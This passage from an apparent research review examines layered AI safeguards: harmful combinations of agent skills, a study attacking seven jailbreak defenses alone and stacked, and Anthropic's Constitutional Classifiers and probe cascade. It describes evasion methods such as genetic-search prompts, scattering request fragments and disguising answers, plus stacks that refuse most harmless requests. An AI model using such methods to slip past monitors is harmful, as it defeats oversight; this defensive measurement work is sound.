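For example, u₁ might be the ability to read private files, u₂ the ability to send data to outside addresses, and f the ability to leak private files. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can't leak the files.

Two safe sets of capabilities can combine into an unsafe one only if some rule requires several capabilities at once. If every rule required only one, anything reachable from the two sets together would be reachable from one of them alone, so the combined set would also be safe.

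Spera calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and acknowledges that researchers in logic and computer security already knew the phenomenon. Spera applies it to AI agents and concludes that checking each component cannot guarantee the safety of the system. This conclusion follows from the counterexample, but the counterexample doesn't show how often dangerous rules occur in real systems.

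Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% had at least one step that needed several capabilities together. This figure counts ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a flight price and a visa check before booking, so it doesn't measure how many tasks were dangerous. An automated rule did much of the labeling. Two people checked a tenth of the records, and their agreement was substantial on the larger benchmark, but a planned replication on two more benchmarks is still pending.

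### Harmless skills, harmful agents

*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) looked directly for dangerous combinations of agent skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and reference files that people download to help an agent with a particular kind of task. Online marketplaces scan skills for malicious content, but mostly one at a time.

Zhou and colleagues collected 4,000 public skills and chose eight harmful outcomes, including stolen passwords and damaged files. For each outcome, they picked 70 pairs of skills whose functions together might produce it, which made 560 pairs. Three security scanners each passed about 98% of these skills. The researchers then ran each pair in a sandbox with a prompt that described only a harmless task, and counted a success if the harmful outcome actually occurred. They repeated this with pairs picked in other ways, and with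 skills that an automated attacker had edited to work together:

| Method of picking pairs | Unmodified skills | Both skills edited |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary functions | 17.0% | 52.3% |
| Relevance to the harmful outcome | 7.1% | 14.1% |
| Random | 3.1% | 4.5% |

The first column is the most direct evidence that separate vetting can fail, because nobody had tampered with those skills. Pairs chosen for complementary functions worked much better than pairs chosen for relevance to the harmful outcome, since two relevant skills may perform the same part of the task. Editing helped little with random pairs, which often lacked a function that the harmful outcome required. Depending on the scanner, 92% to 97% of edited skills still passed.

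Success also depended on the prompt and the underlying model. With a prompt that helped the agent connect the two skills, unmodified pairs succeeded 27.9% of the time when the agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only 9.7% on GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. A model that is better at using several skills together may be more likely to combine them harmfully, although the two models also differ in their safety training.

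These rates assume that the attacker chooses both skills and writes the agent's task. To attack another person's agent, someone would first have to get that person to install both skills, which the study did not test. The 3.1% rate for random pairs is closer to what might happen by accident. Though low, it is not negligible for people who install many skills. Zhou and colleagues also mention two other new benchmarks. SkillReact tests risky sets of skills by the actions agents take, and SCR-Bench covers how capabilities, trust and authorization pass from one skill to another.

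### Limits on combined permissions

The matching defense is to check what an agent's permissions allow in combination. Before adding a skill or tool, the system computes the closure of the capabilities the agent would then have, meaning everything it could do by combining them. The system refuses the addition if the closure contains anything forbidden. Spera shows that this check takes about n + mk steps for n capabilities and m rules with at most k requirements each. With 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of up to three requirements, that is about 16,000 steps, which takes a computer almost no time.

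Checking each agent's actual set of tools is much easier than testing every combination in advance. The 4,000 skills in the October study form about eight million pairs and more than ten billion groups of three, but an agent with 20 skills has only 190 pairs. One closure computation covers all its combinations. The same check works for several agents that cooperate, if the system pools their capabilities first.

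Spera also proposes listing all the minimal unsafe sets in advance, so that later checks only have to look for a match. An unsafe set is minimal if removing any one member makes it safe. The paper classifies deciding whether a given set is minimal as coNP-complete, which would make it very hard. This appears to be a mistake, because minimality can be tested by computing the closure of the set and then the closure after removing each member in turn. The difficulty is that the number of minimal unsafe sets can grow exponentially.

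If nobody has noticed that two capabilities together allow a third, the check will have no rule for it, the closure will not include the third capability, and the system will approve the combination. Complete rules are harder to write for skills, because their instructions are in ordinary language and what they let an agent do depends partly on the model that reads them. The two models in the October study caused harm with the same pairs of skills at very different rates, so a list of rules that was accurate for one model might be incomplete for another.

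Strict limits would also block useful work. An assistant that answers email needs to read private messages and send new ones, and it could leak the private messages by combining those two abilities. Since more than 40% of the tasks in Spera's two benchmarks included a step with joint requirements, a general rule against combining capabilities would stop a large share of ordinary tasks. Narrower rules would block less of this work. For example, a system could let an agent read private files and send messages but require a person's approval before anything from a private file goes to a new address.

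Requiring approval can also fail, because people who receive many harmless requests may start to approve them without reading. Neither study measured how much harm permission limits would prevent or how many legitimate tasks they would interrupt. Developers can measure both by running the same harmful and ordinary tasks with the limits on and off. The developer controls every part of this test, which isn't the case when testing a monitor that tries to link a stranger's accounts.

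## Seven safeguards measured alone and as a stack

Developers also control every safeguard around their own models, so they can test how they work together under attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this with seven safeguards in August 2026, attacking each one alone, then some in pairs, then the whole stack. Unlike Yang, they used an attacker that adapted its prompts to the safeguards it faced.

### The safeguards and the attacks

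The main target was Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model from 2023 with weak safety training. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weak model on purpose, because nobody can measure whether two safeguards fail together if attacks hardly ever succeed. They repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B, also from 2023, which refuses harmful requests much more often. The seven safeguards were:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks prompts containing text that the target model finds very improbable
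- a token statistic, which flags unusual-looking text without using any model
- a guard model with eight billion parameters, which checks both the prompt and the answer
- a probe on one of the target's middle layers
- a probe on one of its early layers
- a priming prompt, which is a fixed instruction that makes the target more likely to refuse
- a perturbation vote, which sends the target four copies of the prompt with some characters changed, checks whether most of the answers are refusals, and returns one from the majority

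They set the likelihood filter, the token statistic and the two probes to block about 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions.

The 100 harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The main attack was a genetic search, which repeatedly varies a population of fluent prompts and keeps the most promising ones. It ran three times on every request, so each safeguard faced 300 attempts. In the second attack, a language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts. It typically tried 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. These are the results on Vicuna:

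| Safeguard | Plain requests blocked | Genetic-search prompts blocked | Attack success, genetic search | Attack success, second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 0% | 72% | 24% |
| Token statistic | 0% | 0% | 74% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 0% | 73% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 0% | 75% | 21% |
| Priming prompt | – | – | 75% | 7% |
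| Perturbation vote | – | – | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 98% | 96% | 3% | 19% |

Only the guard model greatly reduced the genetic search's success rate. The perturbation vote reduced it slightly, and the other five safeguards left it within the range expected with no safeguard. The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of the plain harmful requests but none of the prompts that the search had adapted to it. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt that carried a known attack suffix, a string of odd text at the end, but none of the fluent prompts. If a developer had tested the filter only against the suffix, it would have looked like a complete defense.

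The second attack tried far fewer prompts, which probably explains its lower success rates against most of the safeguards. But it got past the guard model 19% of the time, so the guard model's 3% rate applied only to the genetic search. The genetic search surrounds a request with other sentences, and the guard model usually still detects it. The second attack rewrites the request itself until it reads as harmless. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of these attempts still failed against the guard model, but 78% also failed with no safeguard. The second attack succeeded least often against the priming prompt, which did nothing against the genetic search.

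### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Separate attacks on two safeguards don't measure their shared misses, because the prompts differ. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their own work overlooked this. They now separate three quantities:

- the share of requests that an attacker can get past both safeguards when attacking each one separately
- the share of prompts that both safeguards miss when they check the same prompts
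- the share of requests on which an attacker succeeds against the assembled stack

The formula for the joint miss rate of two layers applies to the second quantity, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs the third.

A small example shows why none of these quantities determines the others. Take ten harmful requests and two filters, one that blocks odd-looking text and one that blocks text with an obviously harmful meaning. An attacker who faces only the first filter gets all ten requests through by writing them in plain, fluent language, and an attacker who faces only the second does so by disguising them in odd text. The first quantity is therefore 100%.

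When all 20 prompts go through both filters, the first filter blocks the odd ones and the second blocks the fluent ones, because their meaning is obvious. No prompt gets past both, so the second quantity is 0%. The third depends on whether the attacker can write fluent prompts that also hide their meaning. An attack on the whole stack always succeeds if this is possible for every request and always fails if it is possible for none. We can't tell from these 20 prompts which is true, because nobody wrote them to beat both filters.

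### What two runs share with no safeguard

Even a correct comparison of separate attacks needs a baseline. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the genetic search three times against Vicuna with no safeguard and compared the runs in pairs. The error correlation φ between the lists of successful requests was 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56 for the three pairs, an average of 0.62. Without a safeguard, this correlation reflects only how consistently the search succeeds on the same requests and the grader scores the answers.

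When they attacked the safeguards separately, the 15 pairs without the guard model had values of φ between 0.49 and 0.65. Compared with the baseline of 0.62, these values are not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses. Only five pairs exceeded the baseline, by at most 0.026, while the three baseline values themselves differed by up to 0.094. No pair had exceeded the baseline after two runs of the experiment, and the third run changed this mainly by lowering the baseline.

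The safeguards still aren't independent, which would require a φ near 0. If attacks succeed against each of two safeguards on 74% of requests and φ is 0.6, they succeed against both on about 66%, compared with 55% under independence. About as much overlap appears in the baseline, which has no safeguards, so these results can't establish that any two mechanisms share a particular blind spot.

For pairs that include the guard model, φ was only 0.01 to 0.11, but values this low don't show that the failures were nearly independent. With failure rates of 3% and about 72%, φ can't exceed about 0.11. The guard model and the likelihood filter reached that maximum, so practically every request that got past the guard model also got past the filter.

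### How much difficulty explains

Some requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard, just as some inputs were hard for every program in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Alotaibi and Ahmed used two methods to estimate how much of the overlap this explains. In the first, they measured how often attacks on each request succeeded against Vicuna with no safeguard, then calculated the correlation that remained after allowing for that rate. The average φ for pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%.

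For the other estimate, they fitted a statistical model to all the attempts:

log-odds of success = α_d + u_i

Here α_d depends only on the safeguard d, and u_i only on how easy request i is. The model assumes that two safeguards fail independently on any given request, so any correlation it predicts comes from differences between requests. It predicted a φ of 0.487, which is 83% of the observed 0.585.

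Both percentages vary with the attack and the model. By the first method, difficulty explained 48% of the overlap under the second attack and only 34% on Llama 2. When nearly every request can succeed against a weak model, the few difficult ones account for much of the overlap.

Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the safeguards to fail together because they all surround the same model. Their results are consistent with that explanation but don't require it. A direct test would keep the safeguards and change the model. The remaining correlation might also come from how the benchmark's requests are worded, or from errors by the grader that scored all the answers.

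### Safeguards that change nothing

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured misses on the same prompts by taking the final prompts from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one with no safeguard, and trying all 800 on every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of exactly 1 because neither blocked a single prompt, so the target gave the same answers as it would have with no safeguard. The token statistic blocked seven prompts, the middle-layer probe 30, and the guard model 786.

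Running the same prompts with no safeguard reveals this problem. If a safeguard's results correlate almost perfectly with those of the unprotected model, it isn't changing the outcome, regardless of what it has in common with the other safeguards.

A safeguard can block many prompts but stop few attacks that would have succeeded. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so its results still closely matched those of the unprotected model (φ = 0.965). The token statistic blocked only 295 prompts, but its φ was lower, at 0.52, because many of those prompts would have succeeded.

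A safeguard can also make a model easier to attack. The perturbation vote works when changing a few characters breaks an attack, so that most copies get a refusal. If the changes disrupt the model's tendency to refuse, most copies may get a harmful answer, and the vote will return one. On Llama 2, prompts designed to beat the vote succeeded 53% of the time with it and 42% without it, though the difference could be due to chance. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested six defenses that act on the prompt, and in 11 of 30 combinations of model and defense, attacks succeeded more often with the defense than without it.

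### The assembled stack

For the third quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed used the genetic search to attack the stack of safeguards directly. They had predicted the result from the share of requests that got past every safeguard in the stack when each was attacked alone, and they compared the two. Because the guard model blocked nearly everything, they also tested a stack of the other six.

| Stack | Predicted from separate attacks | Strongest member alone | Attacked as a whole |
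|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Token statistic and perturbation vote | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| All seven | 2% | 3% | 2% |

The six-layer stack let through 57.3% of attacks, compared with the 47.3% predicted from the layers' separate results. Its strongest layer alone let through 64.7%, so stacking achieved less than half of the predicted improvement over that layer. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. On Llama 2, the six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with a predicted 1.3%, and its strongest layer did slightly better alone, at 5.3%.

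Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the search can also produce them. The prediction counts a request only if every separate attack on it succeeded. Any search can fail by bad luck, so requiring several successes makes the predicted rate too low. Against a model with no safeguards, the attacker succeeds on 74% of requests, with a φ of 0.62 between runs. Two runs would both succeed on only about 67% of requests, so the method would predict 67% instead of 74%.

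This probably explains nearly all of the gap for the first pair in the table, because neither safeguard blocked more than seven of the 800 shared prompts. Interactions may have contributed more in the six-layer stack, where the priming prompt and the perturbation vote both change what the target receives. The experiment can't separate the two causes. Either way, a developer who relied on the separate results would have expected better protection than the stack gave.

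With all seven safeguards together, too few attacks succeeded to compare the success rate with the prediction, or to tell whether the other six improved on the guard model alone, which let through 3% of attacks.

### The price in false refusals

Adding the other six safeguards made the system much less useful. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested it on 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench that are matched to the harmful ones, and on 400 more from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. They counted a request as falsely refused if either a filter blocked it or the target declined it.

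| System | Attack success, genetic search | Matched harmless requests refused | OR-Bench requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna with no safeguard | 74% | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% | 35% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 57% | 82% | Not tested |
| All seven | 2% | 83% | 99.5% |

Using all seven safeguards instead of the guard model alone more than tripled false refusals on the matched requests and improved protection against the genetic search only slightly, if at all. The added safeguards might help more against the second attack, which got past the guard model more often, but the results for that attack cover only single safeguards.

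The separate tests also failed to predict how many harmless requests the stack would refuse. Of the 100 matched requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard tested alone, so a developer might have expected the stack to refuse 60%. It refused all 60, plus 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Luck in a search can't explain this gap, because the harmless requests were fixed. The priming prompt makes the target more likely to refuse and the perturbation vote sends it damaged text, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

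Overlap between safeguards reduces the number of harmless requests refused, because two filters that wrongly block the same request do no more damage than one. If the seven had refused independently, they would have refused 81% of harmless requests between them instead of 60%. A layer added because it behaves differently from the others may also refuse different harmless requests. In this stack, interactions between the safeguards more than cancelled the benefit of the overlap.

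The stack would refuse a smaller share of everyday requests, since both benchmarks contain requests that resemble harmful ones. On Llama 2, the full stack stopped all 300 attacks but also refused all 500 harmless requests. Llama 2 refused half of the matched requests even without safeguards, but the result still shows that a low attack success rate means little without the false refusal rate.

### Grading errors and old models

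An AI grader judged each answer five times, and the majority verdict determined whether the attack had succeeded. When the grader scored the same answer twice, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time. It also declined to judge 240 of about 8,000 answers, and a second grader found that 167 of those were successful attacks. Counting the unjudged answers as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards.

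One of the researchers then labeled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, mostly answers on which the grader had been inconsistent or had declined to judge. The grader had marked as successful only 69% of the attacks that the researcher did. Using the researcher's labels raised attack success by up to six percentage points per safeguard and left no pair above the baseline. Errors of this size are too small to explain the difference between 3% and 74%, but they could easily change the order of safeguards that scored between 72% and 75%.

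The age of the targets is a bigger limitation. Both models are small and more than three years old, and Alotaibi and Ahmed make no claim about the largest current models, companies' own stacks or attacks over several turns. The exact rates probably don't apply in those cases, but the two baselines are still needed. Any team that compares separate attacks needs to know how similar two runs are with no safeguard, and any team that compares misses on shared prompts needs to know what the model would have done without safeguards.

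Their method also works worst on good safeguards, because they seldom fail. On Llama 2, the search succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests, and the three baseline values varied too much to compare with any pair, from 0.17 to 0.50. Evaluating production systems such as Anthropic's classifiers, discussed below, therefore requires other kinds of evidence.

### Combinations that helped

Other studies have found larger benefits from combining defenses. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. It used 11 attacks that disguise a harmful request, for example as mathematics, code or text inside an image. The study counted a request as a success for the attacker if any of the 11 attacks worked. Averaging over the attacks instead made the attacker look about four times weaker.

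One defense has the target model transcribe any image and restate the request in plain language, then gives the result to a guard model. This helps because a guard model that reads only text can't see a request inside an image. Such guards blocked none of the requests in most kinds of image, but transcription raised this to between 67% and 90%. The other defense paraphrases the prompt several times, collects the answers and returns one from the majority. The table gives attack success on 100 harmful requests, with a small open-weight model as the target:

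| Disguise | No defense | Paraphrase and vote | Transcription and guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 1% |
| Partly covered text in an image | 27% | 25% | 8% |
| Code | 59% | 2% | 46% |
| Request scattered over an image | 34% | 51% | 31% |
| Any of the 11 attacks | 89% | 81% | 68% |

Neither paraphrasing nor the guard model is strong alone, because an attacker can choose a disguise that the defense handles badly. But paraphrasing works best against code, where the guard model is weak. Paraphrasing turns a program into a summary that no longer runs, so the target doesn't assemble the hidden request.

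Zhang and colleagues combined the two by sending whatever passed the guard model to the paraphrasing defense. Attack success fell from 72% to 55%. The combination stopped attacks on 25 requests that had succeeded before, but attacks on eight others newly succeeded. False refusals stayed at 64%. When the guard model also checked the text before the target restated it, attack success fell to 30%, the lowest in the study, but the system refused 84% of harmless requests.

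They tested this combination on only one guard model and one target, and describe it as a direction for further work. Repeated runs of the same configuration differed by up to about 10 points, so the 17-point drop is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. In an earlier version of the test setup, part of the paraphrasing defense could read the original, undisguised request, which a real defender never sees. That made the strongest combination look better than it was, with attack success at 21% instead of 30%.

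In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove documents related to biological weapons. The strict version of the filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training. They tested the models with questions about less dangerous biology, as a stand-in for weapons knowledge.

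The filtered models still lacked most of the filtered-out knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on relevant text, but they could answer a question if the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, had the opposite strengths. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt included the passage. But circuit breaking alone quickly stopped working after further training, even on text unrelated to biology. The combination also resisted some other attacks better than either defense alone, including prompts that contain example questions and answers.

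### What the helpful combinations had in common

In both studies, the second defense worked against an attack that the first was known to handle badly. Paraphrasing destroyed the code that got past the guard model, and circuit breaking interfered with information in the prompt, which filtering the training data can't remove. The seven safeguards on Vicuna also used very different mechanisms, but four of them changed almost nothing when given the attackers' prompts. Different mechanisms therefore make a combination worth testing but don't show that it works. Yang suggests that fixed rules and AI judges differ more than any pair in the seven-layer stack, which might help explain why their misses overlapped so little, but this is a judgment rather than a measurement.

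With the paraphrasing defense alone, the target refused 24% of harmless requests, compared with 26% with no defense. On Vicuna, the priming prompt raised these refusals from 8% to 39% and did not protect against the genetic search. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, found a related pattern in vision-language models. Combining defenses that make a model more inclined to refuse everything increased safety but made the model less helpful, while combining defenses that help it distinguish harmful from harmless requests preserved more of its helpfulness. There were exceptions, and one of their best combinations joined two defenses of the first kind.

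Developers can't test every possible stack, so they have to narrow the choice. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) first choose the best defenses at each stage, such as before or after the model answers, and then test combinations across stages. They consider attack success, usefulness and memory use together. This saves a great deal of testing, but a defense that looks mediocre within its stage may be dropped even if it would have caught attacks the others miss. Paraphrasing could easily have been dropped this way, since by itself it lowered overall attack success only from 89% to 81%.

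Defenses that complement each other against separate attacks can still fail against a combined one. O'Brien and colleagues also tried an attack that first trained the model further and then gave it a passage containing the answer. None of their defenses resisted it, including filtering with circuit breaking, probably because the extra training weakened the circuit breaking and the passage then supplied the knowledge that filtering had removed.

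## Anthropic's input and output classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, guard models that stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers protect large commercial models, unlike the seven safeguards on Vicuna, and paid attackers have spent thousands of hours trying to get past them. Anthropic has redesigned the classifiers, partly because the first version judged prompts and answers separately.

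### From a written policy to two classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version of the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several styles. Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results and a large collection of harmless text. To cover a new danger, it can edit the list and generate new examples.

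The input classifier reads the whole prompt, and the output classifier reads only the answer. After each token (a word or part of one), the output classifier estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate is too high. Its designers knew that it might miss a harmful answer written in a secret code, so they trained the input classifier to block prompts meant to set up such a code.

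### Tests of the first version

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to all ten test questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. No report contained answers to more than five questions that matched that model's full detail. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical as a product.

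One report did seem to answer every question. This happened because a fault in the software around the classifiers let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier by itself would not have revealed the fault.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer added, using a sample of the attackers' prompts. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and then adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks that got past the input classifier. Without a figure for the output classifier alone, we can't tell whether the two classifiers' misses were independent.

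Sharma and colleagues also assume independence when they estimate how much partial success helps an attacker. They treat building a weapon as a series of steps and give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If one jailbreak tends to work on every step or on none, the chance could be as high as 60%. They acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification and present the model only as an illustration.

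Anthropic improved the system by expanding the list of permitted subjects, adjusting the thresholds and using smaller classifiers. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but they rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. Compute use rose by 23.7%.

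For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The prototype had withstood more hours of attack, so its record did not carry over to another system built the same way. Anthropic notes that the challenge was easier than a real attack in some respects. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in practice it could have responded to the attacks it saw.

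### What two separate checks missed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing revealed. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text so that the input classifier didn't recognize it. They could also get the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so well that it made sense only to someone who had read the prompt.

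The output classifier did not receive the prompt, so in those cases it had only one of the two inputs it needed, as in the exclusive-or example. More training on answers alone could not have fixed this.

These attacks usually made the model's answers worse. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues were not very reassured by this, because the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the quality of answers less. Zhu and colleagues later found that more capable models lose less performance under jailbreaks, which supports that concern.

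Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then rereads it together with the answer as the model writes. If the pieces of a request look harmless in the prompt, the classifier may still recognize the request once the model starts to put them together. It can also use the prompt to interpret a disguised answer. The input classifier worked well in this role without special training. The new system cost about 50% more to run because this larger classifier had to read the answers too.

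When a classifier reads both the prompt and the answer, text that an attacker writes in the prompt to mislead it about the request may also mislead it about the answer. For this reason, *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) used output classifiers that are not given the prompt. Anthropic could have kept its output classifier alongside the exchange classifier, but it tested the simpler system without it.

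### A cheap check before an expensive one

To cut the cost, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front. It reads every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to block them. If the first stage costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e of requests, then

expected cost per request = c₁ + e · c₂

In Anthropic's system, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute per request as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic to it. Suppose they use 1 and 3 units per request. For 1,000 requests, the first classifier uses 1,000 units and the second uses 100 × 3 = 300. The total is 1,300 units, or 1.3 per request, compared with 3 if the stronger second classifier ran on every request. The first classifier accounts for 77% of the total, which is the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

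This cascade saves money but doesn't protect in the way a stack does. An attack succeeds if either stage misses it, because the second stage never reads what the first lets through. Let p₁ be the first stage's miss rate and p₂ the second's miss rate on the harmful exchanges that reach it. Then

miss rate of the cascade = p₁ + (1 − p₁) · p₂

With p₁ at 1% and p₂ at 5%, the cascade misses about 6% of harmful exchanges. If both classifiers read every exchange, either could block it, and their misses were independent, only 0.05% would get through. Shared misses don't raise the cascade's miss rate. If the second stage would also have missed everything the first one missed, the cascade would miss 5%, the same as the second stage alone.

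Anthropic therefore set the first stage to flag the vast majority of attacks in its own red-teaming data. This causes many false alarms, but they only add computing time, because the second stage can still allow the request.

### Adding a probe

The production version replaces the first classifier with a probe. The probe reads activations that the protected model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues based on Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion.

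Training the probe is difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, and a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. Anthropic's method gives most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so training doesn't penalize the probe for giving a harmless opening a low score. The method also averages the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word doesn't cause a block.

In production, the probe scores every exchange as the model answers. If the score passes a threshold, the stronger classifier scores the exchange too, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. If we count the probe's own compute as zero, each request uses an average of 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 of the units above. This is about an eighth of the earlier 1.3, in line with the saving Anthropic reports.

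The probe also improved the decisions. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe alone did nearly as well as the stronger classifier, and the two together did much better than either alone. Combining two separate classifiers helped less. The probe's scores correlated less with the stronger classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all three were trained on similar data. Yang's rules and AI judges showed a similar pattern.

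Averaging probably helps because few harmless requests get high scores from both. Developers can then lower the threshold without refusing more harmless requests, so two moderately high scores are enough to block an attack. However, a very low score from one can cancel a high score from the other, which an attacker might exploit. The test used stored attacks, and the researchers chose each pair's weights on the same data they used to score it, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. Anthropic had found in 2025 that probes could work as a low-compute first stage, but said they needed testing against adaptive attacks.

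### Four systems compared

Red-teamers attacked all four designs, with rewards that rose to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack answered at least six of eight questions in at least half the detail of a model without safeguards:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Cost relative to first design | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
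| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and well documented. The evidence that each design is harder to attack is weaker, because few vulnerabilities were found. If the exchange classifier were no better than the first design, a result at least this favorable to it would occur about a quarter of the time. For the production system, the figure is about 15%. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and a result that good would occur a little less than 5% of the time if they were no better than the first design. Judging the whole exchange therefore probably helps, but the vulnerabilities are too few to rank the three newer systems.

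These calculations don't account for differences between the red-teaming campaigns. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced half of the questions, changed the rewards and gave the attackers sample questions with the grading criteria. The systems also protected different Claude models.

The refusal rates also need careful interpretation. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the production system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. But when they rebuilt the first design for their comparison, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The rates for these four systems are averages over ordinary traffic, in which few people ask about dangerous biology or chemistry. The probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

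### What the hours measure

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the production system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions. This is good evidence that people with similar skills, tools and rewards would need a long time to find a universal jailbreak. That delay matters because many would-be attackers have less skill than paid red-teamers, and a provider may close an account that keeps setting off its classifiers.

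The paid program's result is much weaker evidence about better attackers. Nobody in the program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade in 569,000 attempts, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The total number of hours counts an hour of a newcomer trying well-known techniques the same as an hour of an expert building a new one, so a thousand more hours from newcomers may add little evidence.

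Tests with fixed attacks can mislead in the same way. When McKenzie and colleagues, from FAR.AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested a research pipeline, the best ready-made attack never succeeded, but an attack that targeted the pipeline's parts succeeded 71% of the time. They warn that red teaming with a time limit could lead people to severely overestimate a system's security.

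The total also depends on what counts as success. In the 2025 program, many of the best-scoring reports reworded the question until it was nearly harmless, or produced very long answers that happened to match the grading criteria. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the attackers had mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. Strict grading can undercount instead, because an attack that answers five of eight questions isn't a high-risk vulnerability but may still give someone dangerous help.

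Finally, the hours of testing apply to one version of one system. The probe depends on the activations of the model it protects, so each new model needs a new probe, and thresholds and rules change too. Even if the system stays the same, a test that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on how common failures could be.

### Safeguards on current models

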